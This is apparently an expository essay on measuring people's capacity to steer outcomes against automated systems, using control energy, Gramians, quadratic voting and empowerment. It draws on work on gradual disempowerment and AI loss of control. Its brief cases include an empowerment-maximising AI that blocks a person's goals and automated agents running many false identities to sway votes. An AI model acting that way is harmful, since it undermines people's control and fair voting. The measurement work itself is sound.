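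Squared effort assumes that each further unit of input a person supplies takes more effort, in proportion to the amount already supplied. If an input u takes u² effort, the next unit takes about 2u. That could describe a volunteer who finds the first hour of campaigning in a week almost effortless and the thirtieth exhausting. It doesn't describe someone who must first register or join a party, because then the first unit takes the most effort.

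In *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017) derive a squared cost from how people respond to payments. A planner pays people to switch to some action, starting with those who are nearly indifferent and need the least. If people are spread evenly, someone at distance x from indifference needs a payment proportional to x. Persuading a share y of the population then costs ∫ x dx from 0 to y, which is y²/2.

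Perfectly targeted payments require the planner to know how close each person is to switching and to pay each no more than necessary. Governments usually have to offer the same subsidy to everyone who qualifies, including people who would have acted anyway. Suppose 40 per cent already act and, leaving aside influence between people, a subsidy of y draws in a further share y, so the cost is (0.4 + y)y. Drawing in a further 1 per cent of people then costs 82 times as much as it would with perfectly targeted payments, and when y is small the cost is nearly proportional to y.

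### An economic model with the same cost

In the main model of Galeotti and colleagues, each person chooses how much effort to put into something, such as an investment. The matrix G records who is linked to whom, and b lists each person's own incentive to act. Once everyone has responded to everyone else, their actions are

a = (I − βG)⁻¹ b.

If β is positive, one person's effort encourages their neighbours, and if β is negative, it discourages them. The planner can change the incentives, but the sum of the squared changes must stay within a budget C.

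For example, take two people joined by a link of weight 1, with β = 0.5. Changing both incentives equally moves their actions by twice the size of the change, while changing them by equal amounts in opposite directions moves their actions by two thirds of it. Moving the actions one unit in opposite directions therefore takes nine times the budget needed to move them one unit in the same direction. With β = −0.5, the two results are reversed. The matrix (I − βG)⁻² plays the role of the Gramian when G is symmetric, although the model has no time horizon and describes only the actions people settle on.

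The planner in this model wants to raise total welfare rather than reach a given target. With a large budget, the best plan spends nearly all of it on one pattern of changes. If people encourage one another, the plan moves everyone in the same direction and moves the most central people furthest. If they discourage one another, it tends to move neighbours in opposite directions. *Welfare and Distributional Effects of Joint Intervention in Networks* (2022) extends the model to a planner who can also change the links, as a platform can when it decides who sees whose posts.

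The exact cost function matters less when the budget is small. Galeotti and colleagues show that their small-budget result holds for any cost that treats everyone alike, is separate for each person near zero, and curves smoothly upwards from zero. A cost proportional to the size of the change has a corner at zero, so it doesn't qualify. With that cost, the planner should spend the whole budget on a single person.

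### An exchange rate between unlike inputs

Adding squared hours to squared dollars requires an exchange rate, which the input cost matrix R supplies. The cost of a set of inputs becomes u′Ru. If R is diagonal, with entries r₁, r₂ and so on, this is r₁u₁² + r₂u₂² + …

Measuring each input in a new unit, √r times the old number, turns the cost back into a plain sum of squares. The same change divides each column of B by its √r, so the input matrix becomes BR^(−1/2) and the Gramian becomes

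W = BR⁻¹B′ + ABR⁻¹B′A′ + A²BR⁻¹B′(A′)² + …

Halving the weight on an input therefore doubles its part of the Gramian. In the rent example, people had the Gramian diag(4, 0.01) for public support and rents, and software had diag(1, 1). If the weight on automated inputs falls to a hundredth of its original value, the automated Gramian becomes diag(100, 100). The human share of the capacity to move support then drops from 80 to 4 per cent, even though a unit of input from either people or software has the same effect as before.

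A fall in the price of computing could justify the lower weight, since an operator with a fixed budget could then do more. But an analyst who chose that weight for no good reason would get the same Gramian.

Changing the exchange rate between human and automated inputs multiplies every ratio of human to automated capacity by the same factor, so the ratios keep their relative sizes. The ratio was 4 for support and 0.01 for rents, and with the lower weight it is 0.04 and 0.0001. Either way, it is 400 times smaller for rents than for support. Likewise, if the ratio for rents halves over ten years at one fixed exchange rate, it halves at every other. This no longer holds if the exchange rate differs between automated inputs, because then the pattern of directions can change as well.

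Zhao (2020), in *Relations among Open-loop Control Ability, Control Strategy Space and Closed-loop Performance*, proposes dividing each input by its rated value, the largest value it normally takes. This is the same as setting r to one over the square of the rated value. It works for Zhao's example of an electric motor, where the rated voltages are known. The rated value might be one vote for a voter and forty hours a week for an official, but a program its owner can copy at will has no obvious maximum.

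### Other limits on effort

No choice of R helps if the cost isn't quadratic in the first place. Suppose someone cares about a single outcome, and let h be the effect on it, by the deadline, of one unit of a given input at a given time. The furthest that the outcome can move depends on which limit the inputs obey:

| Limit | Reachable set | Furthest move of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Squares of all inputs add up to at most 1 | Ellipsoid | Square root of the sum of all h² |
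| Each input is at most 1 in size | Polyhedron with parallel opposite faces | Sum of all \|h\| |
| Sizes of all inputs add up to at most 1 | Polyhedron whose corners each use one input once | Largest \|h\| |
| Sizes of the inputs in each period add up to at most 1 | Sum of one such polyhedron per period | Largest \|h\| in each period, added up |

Votes fit the second row best, money often fits the third, and attention fits the fourth. In the two-node network with a link of 0.1 and a horizon of two steps, node 1 can move by 1.12, 1.5 and 1 under the first three limits, respectively. Node 2 can move by 0.1 under all three, because only one push can reach it within two steps.

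### Votes

A voter has one vote at each election, and an unused vote doesn't carry over to the next. Suppose voters together can move a policy by at most 1 at each election, and half of any change fades before the next. The lowest-energy way to move the policy by 1.5 over three elections uses inputs of 0.29, 0.57 and 1.14, but the last input exceeds the limit of 1. The voters can still reach the target by abstaining at the first election and using their full weight at the next two.

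When inputs are capped, reaching the furthest states requires every input to be at its maximum or minimum at all times, so the only choice left is when to switch between them. *Reachability Analysis for Design Optimization* (Nguyen, Cortés and Kramer, 2026), a study of aircraft manoeuvrability, states this result without proof. It does prove that each input switches at most once when there are two state variables and two different modes that don't oscillate.

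Time is then a more natural graded measure than energy. Zhao points out that the reachable set grows with each step, so the least time needed to reach a target is the first step at which the set contains it. In the policy example, a move of 1.5 takes two elections, and a move of 2 is impossible in any number of elections. The energy formula gives 3 units for the move of 2 over an unlimited horizon, which makes it look possible.

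Replacing the energy budget with a cap can also reverse which side looks stronger. Suppose 25 voters can each move an outcome by 0.1 per unit of input, and a company's software has a single setting that can move it by 1 per unit. Moving the outcome by one unit takes the voters 4 units of energy and the software 1, so the software looks stronger. But if every input is capped at 1, the voters can move the outcome by 2.5 and the software by only 1. An energy budget of 1 shared among the voters would let each cast only a fifth of a vote, but in reality one person's voting doesn't reduce how much anyone else can vote.

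Quadratic voting charges v² dollars for v votes. Lalley and Weyl (2014) study this rule for a choice between two alternatives in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*. A voter gains from one more vote in proportion to how much they care about the result and how likely the vote is to change it. They keep buying until the marginal price, 2v, equals that gain. If everyone sees the same chance of changing the result, someone who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes and pays nine times as much. The vote total then reflects the sum of how much everyone cares. Only a quadratic price does this, because only then is the marginal price proportional to the number of votes.

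Lalley and Weyl also show that the assumption of equal chances is false. If one side has more support on average and the result changes sharply over a small margin, an extreme opponent may think it worth buying enough votes to overturn everyone else's choice. The probability that such a person exists is roughly proportional to one over the number of voters, so with many voters the mechanism still almost always picks the alternative with the higher total value.

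*A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) describes versions of quadratic voting in which voters spend tokens instead of dollars. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) studies voters who divide a fixed budget among several issues. With 100 tokens, a voter can cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four. The possible vote combinations fill a ball, as inputs do under an energy budget. The choice between dollars and tokens is a choice of R. Dollars give more weight to people who can easily spare them, while equal token allotments give everyone the same budget.

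### Money

A campaign that buys a few advertisements at the going rate pays in proportion to the number it buys, so the sum of absolute inputs is the natural measure of cost. *Fast Fuel-Optimal Constrained Impulsive Control with Application to Distributed Spacecraft* (2026) describes the reachable set for the same kind of budget, measured in fuel. Any state a spacecraft can reach with several manoeuvres is a weighted average of states it could reach by using the whole budget on one. Likewise, a spender moves a single outcome furthest by putting all the money into the most effective purchase.

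This can reverse a comparison too. Suppose a tenants' campaign can canvass in 100 districts, and each unit of effort in a district moves the city's average support by 0.1. An automated advertising system has one channel, which moves average support by 0.5 per unit of effort. Raising support by one unit takes the tenants 1 unit of energy and the advertising system 4. If each unit of effort costs one unit of money, it costs the tenants 10 and the advertising system 2. The tenants use less energy because they can spread their effort across many districts, but spreading effort saves no money when the price per unit is constant.

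Spreading a budget across channels saves money if each channel has diminishing returns. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses an illustrative model in which a campaign divides its budget among 543 constituencies, and spending s in a constituency shifts the vote there by an amount proportional to √s. The money needed is then proportional to the square of the shift, so if an analyst defines the input as the shift instead of the spending, squared input is exactly proportional to the money spent.

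Good evidence supports diminishing returns, but much less supports square-root returns specifically. *The price of a vote* (Melo, Reis and colleagues, 2018) finds that the top candidates in proportional elections spend more per vote than poorer and less successful ones, and attributes this to competition between campaigns. But comparing candidates doesn't show what one candidate would gain by spending more. *Can money buy control of Congress?* also describes diminishing returns, and notes that a rival who matches the spending reduces its effect.

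According to Slate, the economist Steven Levitt found that doubling a campaign's spending wins about 1 per cent of voters. For the average loser in 2008, that meant about $175 per extra vote, while a 2009 estimate by Thomas Stratmann implies $59. If every doubling added one percentage point, gaining five points would take 32 times the money and gaining ten would take 1,024 times. Spending would then rise much faster than under a squared cost, where doubling the gain takes four times the money.

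Returns also depend on who is spending. Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte, in *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote*, find that radical and extreme parties get much lower returns than mainstream ones, partly because voting for them carries a stigma. So each party's spending needs its own entry in B, even when the currency is the same, because a dollar is not equally effective for every party.

### Attention

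Someone with an hour a day for public affairs can't save Monday's hour for Tuesday, and an hour spent on rents isn't available for schools. The limit applies to the sum of the inputs in each period. Zhao lists this kind of limit among the common ones in engineering. With a single issue it works like the cap on votes, and with a single period it works like a money budget.

An energy budget is a poor model of limited time when there are many issues. Spending a tenth of an hour on each of 100 issues takes ten hours, but it uses one unit of energy, the same as spending one hour on a single issue.

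Suppose an hour of a person's attention can move any one of 100 issues by 1. Software has a separate channel for each issue, with a maximum input of 1 and an effect of 0.5 per unit. Moving all 100 issues by 0.1 takes the person 1 unit of energy and the software 4, so the person looks stronger. But if the person has only one hour, they can move all the issues by just 0.01 each, while the software can move each by 0.5. People could therefore win any single issue they spend the hour on and still lose most of the others, because they have no time left for them.

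A limit on hours still lets a person split their time among any number of issues. The survey by Ballotta and colleagues covers a stricter alternative, in which only a fixed number of inputs can be active at once. That may be closer to how people follow public issues, since understanding each one takes some minimum effort.

### Splitting one actor into many

Squared costs also depend on how many channels the analyst counts. Suppose an actor wants to give a node a total push of p. Through one channel this takes p² units of energy. Through N identical channels, each supplies p/N and the total is

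N × (p/N)² = p²/N.

The same result appears in the Gramian. If b is the column for one channel, N copies of it add N × bb′ to BB′, so the actor's Gramian is N times as large. In the rent example, replacing the software's channel for public support with ten identical ones lowers the human share from 80 to 29 per cent. With a thousand, the share falls to 0.4 per cent.

*U-centrality* (Zheng, Massai and colleagues, 2025) models a network in which neighbours move towards each other's opinions and the total of all opinions changes only with outside input. Raising that total by c in time T takes c²/T units of energy if the input goes through one person, whoever that is, and c²/(nT) if it is spread evenly across all n people. The network contributes nothing to this saving, because each unit of input raises the total by the same amount wherever it enters. If effort were proportional to input rather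 than to its square, both plans would take c units of effort.

Whether copying adds real capacity depends on why marginal cost rises. Ten volunteers who work an hour each make a smaller total sacrifice than one who works ten hours, because each stops before getting tired. Software doesn't tire, and ten copies of a program use about as much computing in an hour as one copy does in ten hours, so the squared measure shows a saving that doesn't exist. If marginal cost rises because the audience tires of the message, extra accounts help only if they reach different people.

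Copies can still bring other advantages. If each account has its own cap, as when a platform limits the number of posts, N accounts can push N times as hard as one. They can also finish sooner. An analyst should model these gains as the result of getting around a limit or saving time.

The false saving disappears if the analyst adds the copies' inputs together before squaring, or gives each of the N copies a weight of N in R. Both methods treat the copies as one actor, so the analyst first has to know which accounts have the same owner. Gentil and Bhaya likewise apply the squared penalty once to an input that several people receive.

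Quadratic voting has the same weakness. One person pays $10,000 for 100 votes, but someone with 100 false identities can buy one vote under each name for $100 in total. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* notes that voters who secretly collude can also bring the price down from quadratic to linear.

Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, estimates how much cheating it would take to do serious harm in a vote the size of California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage. For a distribution in which a few people have very strong preferences, the figures are roughly:

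| Method | Nobody expects it | Others expect it and respond |
|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents collude | 3 to 7 people | About 1,000 people |
| One person uses false identities | 12 to 24 identities | Hundreds of thousands of identities |

Cheating is less effective when other voters expect it, because they see a greater chance of a close result and buy more votes. Weyl derives these results by approximation and is at least 90 per cent confident in the main claims. Weyl also argues that the authorities would notice a fraud involving hundreds of thousands of identities. Automated agents could make that many identities much cheaper to run, so protection against fraud would depend mainly on checking that each registered voter is a real and separate person. Most online platforms have no equivalent of an electoral roll, so an analyst who treats each account as a separate input may be counting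 duplicates made by one person.

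## Building an index of human steering capacity

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. People exert some of that influence deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The rest comes from these systems' dependence on people. Workers earn about 60 per cent of US GDP, and a government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens, much as it does in oil states that can fund themselves without taxing their citizens. Companies that profit from the change can then spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which reduces people's influence over politics and culture too.

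### What the proposed metrics count

The paper calls for ways to measure this loss. Besides the shares of decisions and content mentioned earlier, it proposes tracking AI's share of GDP, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are. For politics, it suggests tracking how well democratic procedures still change outcomes and how complex legislation is, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) reports that no widely accepted metrics exist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that society's capacity to control AI has no agreed measure on a single scale.

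*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) comes closest to measuring human influence on culture with a single number. It proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index, a weighted average of four scores: the share of widely consumed work that people create, the share of curation decisions that people make, how much people interact with one another rather than with AI, and the diversity of what AI systems produce and select. If any score fell by more than a set amount within a year, regulators would have to investigate.

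Most of these metrics measure who does the work, which is a poor guide to who has influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, points out that people who use AI to write all their code aren't necessarily disempowered. People can also write every post on a platform without being able to change what it shows. Control energy measures how much effort people would need to change an outcome, whoever does the work. Of the proposed metrics, only the one about democratic procedures comes close to measuring this.

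A measure of steering effort can miss policy drift because it covers only inputs that people choose. If a government stops depending on its citizens' taxes, for example, every vote may have the same effect as before, leaving the human Gramian unchanged, while policy drifts further from what citizens want. An index therefore has to record this drift as well as the effect of each input.

### A procedure

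An index could follow these steps:

1. Choose the outcomes, the units for each, and a target that people have said they want.
2. Choose one or more horizons, and note how often people can really change their inputs.
3. List the human input channels and give each a cost weight.
4. Vary each input slightly at random, or find changes whose timing had nothing to do with the outcomes. Record how every outcome responds while the automated systems keep running.
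5. Calculate the energy people need to move each outcome by one unit, and the energy they need to reach the target from where the outcome is heading.
6. Repeat every year without changing the choices in steps 1 to 3.

For a single outcome, step 5 requires only the effect of each possible unit push on the outcome at the deadline, not the matrices A and B. The energy is one over the sum of the squares of these effects. If people can push three times, with effects of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the squares add up to 0.84 and the energy is 1.19.

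The result gives little information about what people could do if the automated systems in step 4 stopped running, because skills fade. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who never had the assistant.

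### A town's news feed

All the numbers in this example are invented. A town has a social platform, and its residents care about two outcomes: how much local news the feed contains and how civil the posts are. Residents influence the amount of local news by following and sharing, and volunteer moderators influence civility. After either outcome is moved, it returns towards its usual level at a rate of 0.5 per month by itself, and the ranking software adds another 0.5, for a total rate of 1. Moving either outcome by one unit over a year takes 2 units of energy.

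Before the second measurement, the company makes two changes. A new button doubles the effect of residents' input on local news, which cuts the energy to 0.5. An update makes the ranking software pull civility back at 3.5 per month instead of 0.5, which raises the total rate to 4 and the energy to 8. A month after a moderator's push, 37 per cent of it remains in year 1 and only 2 per cent in year 2.

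In both years, people write all the posts and software ranks them all, so the shares of human creation and human curation don't change. The Gramian result depends on the analyst's choices. The first row below is the baseline, which uses the worst-case energy, a one-year horizon and equal cost weights, and assumes the software is running. Each of the other rows changes one of these choices.

| Choice | Year 1 | Year 2 | Apparent change for people |
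|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 8 | 4 times harder |
| Metric: average energy | 2 | 4.25 | About twice as hard |
| Metric: determinant | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| Metric: trace | 1 | 2.125 | About twice as easy |
| Horizon: three days | 11.0 | 14.5 | A third harder |
| Cost weights: moderators' inputs count a tenth | 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 times easier |
| Feedback: software switched off | 1 | 1 | None |
| Task: hold the change, energy per month | 1 | 16 | 16 times harder |
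| Target: fixed, while civility now drifts one unit lower | 2 | 32 | 16 times harder |

Anyone who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing the matching row of the table. The remedy is to fix the choices before the first measurement and publish the energy for each outcome separately. Because each outcome has its own input, the energy for local news falls to a quarter and the energy for civility rises fourfold under any fixed weights. These two figures describe what happened, and most of the disagreement in the table comes from combining them.

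The row without feedback is different because its calculation leaves out the ranking software, which made civility harder to change. It therefore makes civility look easier to change than it is. An analyst who estimated the moderators' influence from a period before the platform had ranking software would make the same mistake.

### One planner or many people

The Gramian gives the energy a single planner would need, but a town's residents disagree about which way to push. Suppose N people each push an outcome one unit up or down, independently and at random. The square of the total push is the sum of N squared pushes, each equal to 1, and N(N − 1) products of two different people's pushes, which average zero. The mean square is therefore N, so the total push is typically about √N.

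If 10,000 people each push by 1 in the same direction, the total push is 10,000, but if they push in random directions it is only about 100. Both cases use 10,000 units of energy, where energy is the sum of the squared pushes. A coordinated group could produce a push of 100 with one unit of energy, because each member would push by only 0.01. Lack of coordination therefore multiplies the energy needed by N, the number of people.

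People are seldom evenly split, though, and a slight majority matters more as the group grows. If 51 per cent of a million people push up and 49 per cent push down, the total is 20,000, far more than the typical random variation of about 1,000. That is still only 2 per cent of what they could achieve together, and it takes 2,500 times the energy a coordinated group would use to produce the same total. The index is best read as an upper limit, to be scaled down by an estimate of how far people agree. Copies of one program can all push the same way without negotiation, so comparing the upper limits for people and programs overstates the relative capacity of people.

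Moon and Boudreaux avoid the single planner by counting decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a decision by agreeing. They propose measuring how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be, and who is in the smallest ones. In a council of nine people, any five can pass a motion. If three AI systems gain votes, a majority is seven of twelve. People acting without the AI systems then need seven of their nine votes, but only four if the AI systems agree with them. At the model's end point, a single smallest coalition decides everything. Coalitions show who has to agree, which the Gramian leaves out, but they don't show how much a decision changes the outcome. For example, a council could keep all its votes while its decisions had less and less effect on rents.

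Another approach is to measure each person's power first and then combine the results. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power as

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where C is the probability that the person would attain a given goal if they pursued it, with later success counting for less, and the sum runs over many possible goals. They suggest setting ζ to 2, which favours reliable options. Two goals that a person can certainly attain give 1 bit, while four goals with an even chance each give none.

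For a population they use −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), which gives the least powerful people the most weight. With ξ = 1, two people who can each attain 8 goals have a combined score of 2. If one can attain 16 and the other 4, the score is 1.68, and it stays below 2 however many goals the first person can attain. The formula adds up reciprocals across people, much as the average energy adds up reciprocals across directions, so both depend heavily on the weakest person or direction.

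### Choosing goals and seeing the results

Chin and colleagues define control as setting goals that are attainable but wouldn't come about anyway, and then reliably reaching them. They object to measuring control only by whether people can reach a given goal. Control in this sense requires the ability to set and revise goals, a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and parts whose goals fit together.

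The steering index mainly measures capacity, which is only what people could do. Chin and colleagues distinguish this from what a system will actually do, giving the example of a powerful heater whose settings never let it run at full power. AI can also reduce human control without gaining any itself, by adding disturbances, as when fake evidence floods a court. An index could include the energy people spend each year offsetting such disturbances.

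Goal-setting is harder to include in the index. Chin and colleagues warn that organisations increasingly take their objectives from AI-generated plans, which tend to focus on things that are easy to measure, such as revenue growth. A council that adopted such a plan and carried it out easily would score well on steering capacity, even though software had chosen its goals. Still, a council that needs little energy to move in many directions can change its goals, and the index can show how much effort that would take. Whether anyone is still thinking about which goals to choose has to be judged from separate evidence, such as how often the council amends or rejects the plans it receives.

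People also need to know what state the system is in and what their inputs do. The forum post gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. This person's capacity would be enormous as measured by the controllability Gramian. Control theory has a counterpart, the observability Gramian, which adds up how much the available measurements reveal about each direction of the state. An index could report both measures for each outcome and mark the outcomes that people could change but can't observe. It would have to count only the measurements people actually look at, because they learn nothing from a public database that nobody reads. The post also suggests more direct tests, such as asking people to predict the system's behaviour, or sending human reviewers cases they should reject and counting how many they approve.

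### When the system changes what people want

Software can also lower the energy people need by changing what they want. In year 2 of the example, raising civility by one unit takes 8 units of energy. If a year of hostile posts has led residents to hope for an increase of only 0.4 units, they need 8 × 0.4² = 1.28 units of energy, less than the 2 they needed in year 1. Steering would look easier than in year 1, although the same increase in civility would take four times the energy.

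This can happen on real platforms. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative. The change persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. Sahoo argues that this kind of cultural influence is hard to notice because people judge a culture by preferences that the culture itself formed, and they may never feel a loss.

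One answer is to keep using the original preferences. Oberman measures disempowerment as the value a person could have attained without an AI adviser minus the value they can expect after relying on one. He judges both by the person's initial preferences and leaves changes in those preferences to future work. Holding preferences fixed also has a drawback, since people change their minds for good reasons. An index tied to what a town's residents wanted ten years ago would count everything they have learned since as a loss.

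The index would be better if it calculated the energy twice, once for people's original targets and once for their current ones. If the energy needed to reach the current targets falls while the energy needed to reach the original ones rises, people may have adapted to what they can get. A comparison group that didn't use the feed would help show whether the feed caused the change, but no calculation can show whether people were right to change their minds.

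### Empowerment, a rival measure

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a different measure of influence, called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that someone's actions can carry into the future state of their surroundings. If nothing is random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures the person can bring about, so eight such futures give 3 bits.

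For a linear system with Gaussian noise, empowerment is closely related to the determinant of the Gramian. Suppose an observer measures each variable of the final state with an error of variance σ². The inputs are random, with an average energy of p along each axis of W, so they give the final state the covariance pW. The entropy of a Gaussian variable with covariance Σ is ½ log₂ det Σ plus a constant. The information that the inputs carry is the entropy of the observed state minus the part due to measurement errors:

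½ log₂ det(pW + σ²I) − ½ log₂ det(σ²I) = ½ log₂ det(I + (p/σ²)W).

If a person's inputs are strong compared with the noise along every axis, empowerment is close to ½ log₂ det W plus a constant. If they are weak along every axis, it is approximately proportional to the trace of W.

Computing the exact value requires dividing the total energy optimally among the axes. An axis with eigenvalue λ gets ν − σ²/λ, or nothing if this is negative, where ν makes the amounts add up to the total. Engineers call this method water-filling. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) derives the solution for continuous time, with random disturbances as well as measurement errors. Its formula leaves out the factor ½, which affects the values but not the comparisons. In the paper's example, empowerment stops growing once the horizon is long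 enough, because the effects of early inputs die out.

In the news-feed example, let σ² be 1 in both years. With a total energy of 200, empowerment hardly changes, from 5.67 bits in year 1 to 5.70 in year 2. With a total energy of only 2, it doubles from 0.58 to 1.16 bits, because the best division in year 2 puts all the energy into local news and none into civility. People appear to have gained influence in year 2, even though one of their two outcomes became four times as hard to move.

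Empowerment also counts influence over things nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two assistants for a person with four possible goals and three steps to act. The first assistant blocks all four goals but gives the person a board of seven switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8³ possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second assistant freezes the board and makes every goal attainable. The person can reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, so there are 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. An AI system that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore act like the first assistant and block all four goals.

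Measures based on goals avoid this problem. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposed an early version as an alternative to empowerment, and Heitzig and Potham's formula develops the idea. These measures need a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them, so they replace the Gramian's assumption of a perfect planner with an assumption about human behaviour. The choice of measure matters even in ordinary settings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ranked 50 situations in each of 1,000 random environments, first by empowerment and then by a score that rises with goal-based power. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, even though every possible outcome was also a possible goal, which should have made the rankings agree more.

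They also propose a figure that a platform could calculate from its own logs. Let P be the share of sessions in which users achieve the goal they were pursuing, and q the chance that a session satisfies a goal picked at random. Then

P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q))

is a lower limit on how much the course of a session reveals about the user's goal. With ten possible goals, a success rate of 60 per cent and a chance rate of 20 per cent, it is 0.55 bits out of a possible 3.32. If users never achieved their goals and the chance rate stayed at 20 per cent, the figure would still be 0.32 bits, because avoiding a goal also reveals it. A platform would therefore have to publish the success rate next to the number of bits.
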